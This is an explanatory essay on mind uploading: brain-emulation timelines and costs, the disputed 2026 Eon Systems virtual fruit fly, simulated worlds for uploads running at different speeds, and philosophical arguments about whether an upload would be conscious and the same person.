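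Most existing models leave H out and keep w constant. Such an emulation might recall its childhood and answer a question sensibly, because those abilities depend on synapses that already exist. Its electrical activity might hold a thought for seconds or minutes, but after that the emulation would have no record of the conversation. This is somewhat like severe amnesia, except that people with amnesia can usually still learn new skills. Zanichelli and colleagues rank models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, and put models with completely static synapses at the simulation end.

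The update rules are hard to find because the methods that show synapses clearly also destroy them, so researchers can't image the same synapse at full resolution both before and after an animal learns something. They can grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways and examine each one afterwards, but these neurons may not behave as they would in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how synapses change in the larval zebrafish, one of the easiest animals to study.

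Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. An unreviewed memo, written with help from an AI model and posted on a web forum in 2026, supports this with examples of how easily chemistry alters people. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of that day's learning. The memo's author also cites a common variant of the COMT gene that changes one building block of an enzyme and, he says, affects thinking style. An upload with slightly wrong rules might therefore be recognisable but learn and react differently, and gradually develop another personality.

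The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Studies of COMT have often failed to replicate, and any effect on thinking is probably small. Benzodiazepines work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals, so they show that small errors in F can be harmful too, and are weaker evidence about H. People also take antidepressants for years without their families thinking of them as somebody else. But a patient can stop taking a drug, whereas an upload with a faulty update rule would apply it to every experience. The errors would build up in its synapses, and its friends might notice nothing in the first week. The builders could not check the upload against the original brain once its friends did notice, because that brain would no longer exist.

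The technicians could still keep the scan and start again with better rules. This would help only if the scan had recorded the right molecules, because they could not go back to the destroyed brain to look for any they had missed.

### When it could happen, and whether AI comes first

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. The costs could easily be ten times higher, he says, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving as late as the end of the century. These dates are informed guesses based on conversations with experts and past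 trends. The human budget also depends on prices continuing to fall, since he estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment.

Schons expects the first human emulations, projected for the late 2040s, to combine data from many brains. They would resemble humans in general but would not be uploads of particular people. Even in animals as simple as worms, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals. Copying a particular person would be a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

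Hanson's 1994 scenario, in which uploads come before human-level AI, now seems unlikely. The forum memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so on Schons's dates uploads would come later. Very capable AI might then speed up the remaining work. Even with such AI, the memo estimates that a first human emulation would take six months if almost everything went right, and more realistically well over a year.

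AI could take over the tracing and design better experiments, but it couldn't make neurons grow faster. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and preparing the tissue takes several weeks. The builders would also want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain. Each stage depends on the one before, so more money can shorten the schedule only so far.

Some of the memo's inputs agree with the 2025 review, including the speed of LICONN and the 3.5 hours of proofreading per human neuron, but others are wrong. The author writes as if 20 electron microscopes had already scanned a whole mouse brain in four years, when nobody has scanned one at this resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the job would take 40 to 50 advanced machines about five years, roughly three times as much microscope time. The memo's appendices, which the AI model mostly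 wrote, also contain an error that makes each swollen block of tissue a thousand times too large. This exaggerates the size of the laboratory but doesn't affect the schedule.

The schedule depends much more on the estimate that 16,000 light microscopes could image one human brain in a year. The author assumes each microscope would combine the fine detail of LICONN with the speed of another system, ExA-SPIM, which images tissue about 56 times faster. But ExA-SPIM's images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron, and nobody has yet demonstrated a machine with both the detail and the speed. At LICONN's actual speed, scanning the brain in a year would take about 900,000 microscopes.

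Six months looks very optimistic even if such a machine works. Finishing the scan in two of those months would require 96,000 of the faster microscopes, and the author estimates that the world now makes a few hundred comparable ones a year, so new factories would have to be built first. Testing whether a mouse emulation learns normally over several months would also take several months, because the living mouse it is compared with can't be sped up. A delay of several years after human-level AI seems more plausible than six months, unless the AI is as good at building factories as it is at designing experiments.

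Schons also doubts that AI will shorten the work dramatically, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling physical tissue. Brain emulation could still come before human-level AI if AI progress stalled, or if investors put anything like the hundreds of billions of dollars that now go into AI into emulation instead. The memo describes investment on that scale as unlikely before human-level AI arrives.

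## What an upload would need from an artificial world

A scan copies a brain, but a brain needs senses to feed it signals and a body to move. Whoever runs an emulation has to supply both, along with surroundings for the body to move through. In the notation used earlier, a brain takes in signals I and produces outputs O. An artificial world adds a second system, which takes in those outputs and sends new signals back:

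z(t+1) = p(z(t), O(t)), and I(t) = s(z(t))

Here z is the state of a simulated body and its surroundings, p is the physics that updates that state, and s stands for the senses, which turn it into signals on the sensory nerves. Every movement changes what the upload senses next. When it reaches for a cup, for example, its outputs move a simulated arm, the arm touches the cup, and the touch comes back as part of I.

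### What happens without senses

Moravec thought a human mind would break down without this loop. He claimed that a person begins to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, because the mind turns up its amplification in search of a signal, like a television tuned to an empty channel. He concluded that an upload needs the illusion of having a body, even though it doesn't need a physical one.

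Later research on flotation tanks gives little support to the claim about hallucinations. According to *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (2018), the association of floating with hallucinations and panic is often a stereotype, and the 1950s experiments that produced unpleasant states did not use a pool of water. People who lay in dark, quiet rooms, for 24 hours in some experiments, generally had few bad effects.

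Floating does produce some odd experiences. In *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST* (Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), 50 healthy people floated for an hour, and altered states went together with a fading sense of the body's edges and a distorted sense of time. In interviews for *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST* (2026), a few people described vivid sights, such as a glowing envelope around the body. All seven who reported such light meditated at least once a month, so they may not be typical. An hour is also much shorter than the twelve hours in Moravec's claim, so the 24-hour dark-room experiments test it better, and their results count against it.

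But neither a tank nor a dark room removes the body. According to *Taking the body off the mind* (2021), floating makes people more aware of their breath and heartbeat. An upload with no simulated body would have no heartbeat, weight, hunger or skin. No experiment on a living person comes close to that, so Moravec could be right about uploads even though his evidence is poor.

Movement gives a better reason to want the loop, since people constantly correct what they are doing by feeling and seeing the result. How closely the simulated body must match the original is less clear. Zanichelli and colleagues set out two views. On one, a person's skills are fitted to a particular body, and hormones and other body chemistry constantly affect the brain, so a generic body might spoil learned abilities and change how the person feels. On the other, any body that responds sensibly will do, provided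 the brain can adapt to it. A frozen emulation could not adapt, because it cannot learn, so it would keep whatever clumsiness the new body caused.

### The fruit fly of March 2026

The best-known attempt to link a copied brain to a virtual body, with signals passing both ways, comes from Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup. In its video, a virtual fruit fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean imaginary dust off its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Researchers had already linked models of worm and zebrafish nervous systems to simulated bodies, as *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) notes.

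The loop runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. If dust lands on the fly's antennae, a program switches on the touch-sensing neurons there. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program checks a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. If the ones for grooming are active, a separate controller moves the front legs. The body runs for 15 milliseconds in the physics engine MuJoCo, the fly's senses change, and the cycle starts again. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains where the parts came from:

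| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Wiring of about 140,000 neurons | Copied from a fly, in the FlyWire connectome |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Predicted from microscope images |
| Behaviour of each neuron | One simple formula for all of them |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |
| Nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord | Missing |
| Links between brain and body | A few neurons, with settings chosen by hand |
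| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | A separate model, which barely affects behaviour |

The missing nerve cord matters most for the video. It has about 15,000 neurons, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), and in a living fly it helps turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated movements of the six legs. FlyWire covers only the brain, and nobody scanned the body, so Andregg's team could not trace the neurons that drive the leg muscles. Eating is a partial exception. The brain map includes MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, and the program uses this neuron to detect eating.

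Eon Systems compares its method to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, and it implies that the brain model can only select among movements the body model can already make. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories, which makes it a frozen emulation.

### The neuron model and the 91%

The formula for the neurons comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming signal g, which change like this:

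dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming signals raise or lower it, and it then leaks back towards rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. Each signal fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. Each time it fires, it raises g in every downstream neuron by 0.275 millivolts per excitatory synapse, or lowers it by the same amount per inhibitory synapse. A resting neuron therefore fires if about 160 of its excitatory synapses receive a signal at the same moment. The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only adjustable number, and it is the same throughout the brain.

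This crude model does surprisingly well. When Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons at a moderate rate, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs. But the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one usually does nothing. The model misses the effect of Phantom, a real neuron type that triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another neuron that was holding the feeding circuit back.

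Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly without saying how it was measured. In The Verge's report, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained that Eon's technical post did not explain the figure. It almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, whose lead author now works at Eon. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91% agreed. If that is the source, the figure measures how well a brain model without a body predicts the effects of switching neurons on and off. It does not measure how accurately the virtual fly walks, grooms or finds food.

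The 91% also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Most of the predictions came from one screen, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them. But only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 92, or 87%. Without that screen, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%. The model was still much better than guessing at finding the types that move the proboscis, since it was right about 10 of the 11 it picked.

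### Why neuroscientists objected

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, privately advised Eon not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. In a later statement, which Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes in part, he accused the company of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who will eventually earn it. He thinks the field mainly lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one could take decades.

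In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, focuses on the body. It describes a "puppet effect", in which the controllers can turn a badly timed or even random signal into something that looks like a step. The surroundings also hide errors, because there may be only one sensible thing for the fly to do at any moment. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston similarly argues in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could produce much the same video.

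Andregg told The Verge that he stood by the claim and that uploading comes in different levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that by this standard the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. He seems right, because although Eon did useful engineering, a body with ready-made movements adds no evidence that the brain is a good copy. The "embodied Turing test" described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* has a similar problem. A virtual animal passes if observers in a virtual environment cannot tell it from a living one, so one with good enough ready-made movements could pass even if its brain were a poor copy. The Carboncopies Foundation would instead compare the activity inside the model with recordings from real brains, and check whether the copy carries an individual's memories.

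### Flies with a nerve cord

A simple way to check whether the wiring produces the behaviour is to scramble it, keep the same body, and see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a newer map that includes the nerve cord. Their virtual flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with scrambled wiring. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands with its senses off, it reached 2%, fewer than a fly wandering at random would.

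In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule did the steering. The network supplied only a single number for how attractive the odour was. Scrambling the wiring made that number wrong, which misled the rule, so the original result had looked like strong evidence that the wiring did the navigating. The replay result is still evidence that the feedback loop matters, because a fly needs feedback to find its way round walls whether a brain or a rule is steering, but it isn't evidence that the copy is good.

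Muñoz Arias also ran maps of a female and a male fly in bodies with several kinds of artificial muscle. Both extended the proboscis in response to sugar, and their legs resisted a push. Neither could stand up, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air without an added controller. After hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing computer games, Mineault judged that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensing to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, September 2026). He called achieving that loop a research-grade problem, which still looks accurate.

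A human upload made from a brain alone would also lack a spinal cord. Its builders could add a generic one, and perhaps pre-trained controllers for walking and speech. That would be fine if the aim is to give a person a usable body, but it would make a poor emulation harder to spot, since the controllers might let an upload with a damaged sense of balance walk normally.

### What the world costs

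Moravec allows 10^15 bits for a mind and a thousand times more for its body and surroundings. Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He put the brain at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second and total sensory input at no more than about 10^8 bits per second. Convincing the senses would therefore take far less computation than running the brain. The simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in fine detail only when someone used a microscope.

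The two figures are only partly comparable, because Moravec's is for storage and Bostrom's is for processing. A world could need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a simulated library that nobody is reading takes up memory but needs hardly any computation.

Rough numbers support Bostrom's argument. If producing one bit of sensation takes k operations, the world needs 10^8 × k operations per second, which matches what the brain needs only when k is between a million and a billion. A good graphics card in a current gaming computer performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per second and fills a high-resolution screen 60 times a second, producing about 10^10 bits per second, so k is about 5,000. At this rate, the senses would add at most half a percent to the computation needed for the brain. Touch and smell may be harder to simulate than pictures, but they would have to take hundreds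 of times more operations per bit to change the conclusion.

Moravec's storage figure of 10^18 bits also looks generous. At Bostrom's maximum rate, that would hold more than 300 years of raw sensation, and residents of the same city could share one copy of its streets.

The amount of computation an artificial world needs depends on how much of it has to exist when nobody perceives it. A room for conversation needs very little behind the walls. A laboratory needs more, because an upload who mixes two new chemicals wants to know how they would really react, and she can't learn that from a program that only draws plausible bubbles. She would have to run a proper simulation of the chemistry or have the experiment done in the physical world.

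Simulating the body could take a lot of computation for the same reason. The body has roughly 30 trillion cells, or about 350 for every neuron in the brain. If a faithful mind needed each of them modelled as carefully as a neuron, the body would take hundreds of times as much computation as the brain, and Moravec's factor of a thousand would be about right. That much detail seems unlikely to be needed, because the brain receives most of its information about the body through nerve signals and the levels of chemicals in the blood, which a program could track without simulating every liver cell. But nobody has tested how much detail the program can leave out, and the fly models don't show this because they mostly ignore hormones.

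### Neighbours who live at different speeds

If an upload runs at 1,000x, its world must also deliver sensations 1,000 times faster. The world's share of the total computation stays the same, because the brain also needs 1,000 times more computation per second. But the higher speed limits how far apart the computers running the brain and the world can be. A signal loop between them that takes 15 milliseconds at normal speed must take 15 microseconds at 1,000x. Light travels 4.5 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go both ways, so the computers must be within about two kilometres of each other.

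Sharing the world with somebody slower is much harder. Suppose a 1x upload and a 1,000x upload meet in a simulated kitchen. He takes four seconds to say a ten-word sentence, which lasts 67 minutes for her. Her reply of the same length lasts four thousandths of a second by his clock. Neither would hear the other, since his voice reaches her as a pressure change every few seconds and hers reaches him as ultrasound. If she walks at a pace that is ordinary by her clock, she crosses the kitchen at four times the speed of sound by his.

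The physics of the room would suit only one of them. An object that falls freely for t seconds drops a distance of ½gt², so to a mind with speed-up s, gravity seems weaker by a factor of s². At 1,000x, gravity would seem a millionth of its normal strength, and the fast upload could not walk the way she learned to, because walking depends on her weight bringing each foot back down. She needs a simulated body and floor that run at the same speed as her mind.

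The simplest solution is for her to slow down to 1x while they talk. The conversation then feels natural to both, but for every hour of it she loses nearly 42 days she would otherwise have experienced. She loses the same amount of time if she pauses between his words instead. If he is also an upload and can afford the computing time, he could speed up to match her, but a biological friend can't.

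Writing wastes less time. She reads his message, spends what feels like a whole day on the answer, and he receives it 86 seconds later. He enjoys the quick, thoughtful replies, but she waits most of a day for a note that takes him one minute to write, and she has to remember what they were discussing. She could also run a second copy of herself at 1x to keep him company, using about a thousandth of the computing power she uses herself. That copy would soon have experiences she lacked, and nobody knows how to merge the two sets of memories afterwards.

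For everyday life, it would be easier to divide the world into districts, each with its own clock and physics, and require people to change speed to move between them. Friends and colleagues would then tend to settle at the same speed. The LessWrong essay on fast minds predicted that distance would split such minds into separate cultures, and differences in speed could split even neighbours on the same computer.

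Anything the districts share would still need rules about who may change it. If the two uploads owned the kitchen jointly and she could act on it at full speed, she could redecorate it before he had time to react. The owners might let her propose changes at 1,000x but allow them to take effect only at a pace he can follow. If he then took ten minutes to consider a new wall colour, she would wait several days of her time for his answer.

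## Whether an upload would be conscious and the same person

A person who uploads hopes to wake up inside the computer. Philosophers use quite different arguments to address whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, so the two questions are best considered separately.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, meaning that it has experiences such as seeing, hearing or feeling pain and doesn't merely react. No instrument can detect this. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two views. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but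 nobody knows how neurons do either, and he sees no difference in principle between them.

In his main argument, Chalmers assumes that a functional isomorph of the brain is possible and asks whether it would be conscious. The isomorph has a computational element for every neuron that gives exactly the same outputs for the same inputs, and the elements are connected in the same way as the neurons. It also has elements for any other parts of the brain that affect the processing. If neurons did something that no program could compute, no program could be an isomorph.

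Suppose, then, that tiny machines replace the neurons of a man called Dave one by one. Each replacement sends the signals that the neuron would have sent, so the rest of the brain carries on as before and Dave behaves as he always would have. If he said he was conscious at the start, he says so at every stage. Meanwhile, his experience must do one of three things:

- vanish suddenly at a particular replacement
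- fade over many replacements
- stay throughout

Suppose Dave's experience vanished suddenly when the machines replaced one component. They could instead replace that component in ten smaller steps, and his experience would either fade over the ten or vanish at one of them. If it vanished, they could divide that step again. In the end, either his experience fades or his whole inner life depends on a single neuron or a piece of one, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. Sharp thresholds in nature, such as the freezing of water, normally change how a thing behaves, but this one would change nothing that anybody could observe.

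If Dave's consciousness faded gradually, then halfway through he might see only in black and white while still sorting red apples from green ones without a mistake and admiring the colours of a sunset. He would plausibly also believe that he saw the colours. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious being whose mind works normally could be so badly wrong about its own experience. Some patients who go blind through brain damage do insist that they can see, but they bump into furniture, and their injuries help explain the mistake, whereas nothing in Dave's brain would be malfunctioning.

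The remaining option is that experience persists even when no neurons remain. Chalmers extends the argument to suggest that the isomorph would also have the same kind of experiences as the original.

The conclusion also covers scanned uploads, provided consciousness depends on how a system works now and not on how it came about. An accurate upload made from slices of a dead brain would have the same organisation as a brain replaced bit by bit with machines. A frozen emulation would not, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. It might still be conscious, as people with severe amnesia are.

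Dave's own testimony can't settle the matter. Moravec's patient uses a button to check each replacement, which is a good test of whether the model of the neurons works. But a working model produces the same reports as the neurons, so the patient will report no change even if part of his experience has gone. Chalmers predicts that once people have partly uploaded friends and relatives who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these uploads are conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but the uploads would behave normally whether or not their experience had faded.

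### Objections from biology

John Searle and Ned Block both argued that even a successful emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers reads them as saying that a system can duplicate our behaviour and still lack consciousness or understanding. Searle called his position biological naturalism, the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of biological processes in the brain. Someone who holds this view can accept that isomorphs, systems with the same organisation as a brain, are possible, but denies that the same organisation must bring the same experience.

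The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the most developed recent case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, and he gathers several objections to the story of Dave.

Some of them attack the premise that an isomorph is possible. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that silicon parts would inevitably work differently from neurons, because a neuron's activity also depends on its metabolism, on electromagnetic fields and on very fine timing. If Dave's behaviour changes along the way, we don't have to conclude from it that he stays conscious. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes straight through cell membranes. Silicon neurons would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at what Seth calls an infeasible number of places. Seth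 also cites evidence that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so even their signalling partly serves to maintain the cell.

These difficulties are serious for machines that have to fit among living cells, but less so for an upload that runs entirely as software. Suppose a program tracked nitric oxide at points 10 micrometres apart throughout a human brain, or about 1.2 × 10^12 points. Updating each point 1,000 times a second, with ten operations per update, would take about 10^16 operations per second, which is within the range Bostrom gave for the whole brain. Metabolism would add many more molecules to track, but the objection looks more like a reason to expect that uploading would take a lot of computation than a proof that it is impossible.

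Block's other objection, that the replacement story begs the question, works even if isomorphs are possible. He argues that if consciousness does depend on biological material, then Dave's experience changes as his neurons are replaced, and he need not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change. This directly denies Chalmers's claim that fading is implausible. The objection seems fair, since Chalmers has shown that fading would be very strange, not that it is impossible. But it gives no independent reason to think that material matters.

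Seth argues that a computer cannot simply take over what the brain does, because that cannot be cleanly separated from what the brain is made of. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and its most basic predictions concern the state of the body, which it has to regulate to stay alive. Emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation. The regulation extends to individual neurons, each of which constantly maintains itself.

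He adds that simulating something usually doesn't make it happen. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. Chalmers uses and accepts the same example, but points out that a simulated computer really does compute. They agree that some properties carry over into a simulation and others do not, but disagree about whether consciousness does.

Seth's account of regulation helps explain why living creatures have the feelings they do, but it does less to show that an upload would have none. An emulated brain could regulate a simulated body through the same loops, so ruling out feelings in an upload requires the further claim that the regulation must involve real chemistry. Seth does not claim to have disproved the opposite view. A commentary on his article, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, notes that he is open to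 conscious machines of unusual kinds that are "in some relevant sense alive". An upload on an ordinary computer would probably not qualify.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, allows that a silicon system could be conscious. It measures consciousness by Φ (phi), roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. One way to estimate Φ is to consider the cut that would divide the system in two with the least damage. Φ is zero if the pieces would work just as they did before, in which case the system is not a single conscious thing, and high if even this cut would disrupt much of the cause and effect within the system.

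Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, not its behaviour. Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, is always zero in a feed-forward network, where signals travel from input to output without looping back. Yet *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a feed-forward network can carry out any function from inputs to outputs. So under this theory, for any conscious system that depends on loops, there could be an unconscious one that behaves the same way, though it may need many more parts.

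A conventional computer does badly by this measure. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), it would probably divide into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore conclude in *Consciousness* (2014) that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". But a silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the way we are. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) mentions neuromorphic computers, which have neuron-like hardware, as a possible example.

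The theory thus allows functional isomorphs but denies that they must share the original's experience. In Chalmers's thought experiment, machines could replace Dave's neurons either with circuits inside his head or with processes on a computer that communicates with his brain by radio. Chalmers treats these as versions of one procedure. On Tononi's theory, Dave might remain conscious with the circuits if they were wired like the neurons, but he would not remain conscious with the remote computer.

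In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Murray Shanahan uses gradual replacement to argue against the theory. As more of Dave's neurons move to a conventional computer, supporters of the theory must say that his experience is fading, even though he behaves normally and insists that he feels fine. This is the oddity that led Chalmers to reject fading. Their claim is also hard to test. The brain and its simulation would give the same answers in every experiment, so no experiment that relies on what subjects say or do could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. Supporters would have to test the theory on brains and assume that it also holds for computers.

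In 2026 Seth, Block and Tononi published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*, but their theories have different consequences for uploading. If Tononi is right, a person who wants to upload would need the right hardware, and a mind that moved between processors from moment to moment, as Moravec imagined in 1986, would be a poor choice. If Seth is right, better chips probably won't help unless the result is something like a living thing.

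The replacement argument still seems a good reason to expect that an accurate upload would be conscious, because each alternative requires a large change in someone's experience without any change in what they think, say or do. But the argument falls well short of proof, because it relies on the alternatives seeming absurd, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule them out for that reason.

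### Two arguments about Dave

Suppose that the upload is conscious. Chalmers offers one argument that it would not be the original person and another that it would.

For the pessimistic argument, imagine that technicians have uploaded Dave without harming his brain. BioDave still has the body, and DigiDave runs on the computer. It is natural to think that the house, the job and the marriage belong to BioDave, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. The argument then runs:

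1. If the technicians leave the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when they leave the brain intact, he is not Dave when they destroy it.
3. So if they destroy the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

In the optimistic argument, machines replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work, for 100 months. Dave(n) is the result after n months, so Dave(0) is the man before the procedure and Dave(100) has no biological brain left.

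1. For every n from 0 to 99, Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If that is true, Dave(100) is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave(100) is Dave.

The second premise relies only on the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the first premise must say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person. Chalmers could then make each step replace a single neuron, and everyone loses single neurons without dying.

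So far the two conclusions are compatible, because a person could survive 100 months of replacement and not survive a scan. They conflict when Chalmers speeds up the replacement from months to hours, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives at each speed, it is hard to see why he would die when the machines replace everything at once. But instant replacement is destructive uploading, which Dave would survive according to the optimistic argument but not according to the pessimistic one. DigiDave cannot both be Dave and not be Dave, so at least one premise in the two arguments must be false.

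### Where the arguments might fail

The "closest-continuer" theory resists the pessimistic argument by holding that Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely. That is BioDave while he exists, but DigiDave if the technicians destroy the brain. The theory therefore denies that the two cases must have the same answer, but it makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on events outside DigiDave. If the upload starts at noon and a technician goes to lunch instead of destroying the brain at once, DigiDave is not Dave at one minute past twelve, although he would have been if the technician had destroyed the brain on time.

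Another answer is that BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave. Taken literally, this makes them the same person, though one may be enjoying a walk while the other has a headache. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a way to avoid this problem. He considered fission, in which surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies and both halves go on working. The original person can't be identical to both resulting people, but his relation to each could contain everything that matters in ordinary survival. On this view, Dave would survive uploading as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either.

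Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, and it seems better than the alternatives because DigiDave's status doesn't depend on what happens to BioDave. Its awkward consequences are mostly legal and social, such as two people having an equally good claim to have bought the same house.

Moravec reached a similar position with a simpler idea. He contrasts "body identity", the view that a person is a particular piece of matter, with "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in that matter. A sentence printed in thousands of books is still one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone. Similarly, two copies of a person are the same person at the moment of copying, but become different people as they have different experiences. Moravec says that nothing is lost if one copy is destroyed immediately, but that destroying it a year later is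 murder.

The comparison with a sentence leaves out what worries people most, because it ignores that people anticipate their own future. If technicians tell BioDave that the copy is running well and that they will now destroy his brain, he probably won't be comforted that only two minutes of experience separate him from DigiDave. Moravec would call his fear an instinct left over from when everyone had only one copy. Moravec may be right, but he assumes the point in dispute when he treats the fear as a mistake.

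The optimistic argument has weak points too. It resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Survival might likewise come in degrees, with each Dave surviving almost completely as the next and much less as later ones. If 99% carried over each month, 0.99^100, or about 37%, would be left after 100 months. But it is hard to say what this is 37% of, because the circuits do exactly what the neurons did, so Dave's memories and character are all still there. Only the biological material has gone, so this objection appeals mainly to people who already think that the material matters. They would also have to explain why people survive the ordinary turnover of matter in their brains.

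Chalmers thinks pessimists do better to accept that a person survives gradual uploading, but deny that the person would still survive if the process were sped up until it was instant. Most people would call a ship the same ship after a crew replaced its planks over several years, but would call an exact duplicate built from new timber a different ship. Perhaps intermediate stages preserve identity, and an instant upload has no such stages.

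If Dave stays awake while machines replace his neurons a few at a time, he has a single stream of consciousness throughout. Chalmers regards this as extremely strong grounds for saying that Dave is still there. The philosopher Barry Dainton argues that a person survives if their consciousness is continuous. Since people also survive dreamless sleep, he counts two experiences as continuous if they would have belonged to one stream had the person been conscious in between. Chalmers interprets Dainton's view as implying that people survive gradual uploading but not destructive uploading.

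Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to destructive uploading because the person would jump from one place to another without passing through the places in between, which ordinary objects don't do. Chalmers answers that a university can move to another town by decree. This is a good counterexample to a general rule about objects, but it is less reassuring about people. A university's location depends largely on what everyone agrees to say, while someone considering uploading wants to know more than whether others will agree to call the upload the same person.

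Chalmers suspects, however, that there may be no deep fact about survival, only various connections between earlier and later selves. If so, even ordinary survival from one day to the next is less than people imagine. The psychologist Susan Blackmore accepts this and, according to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), finds it liberating. On that view, someone who came to care about their upload as they now care about their future biological self would not be making a mistake.

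### What philosophers believe

The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter, but not about uploading. Their answers varied with their theories of personal identity. Among those who thought that psychological continuity makes someone the same person, 67% chose survival and 22% death. Among those with a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% death. The 2020 survey included more philosophers and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

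| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27% | 54% | 18% |

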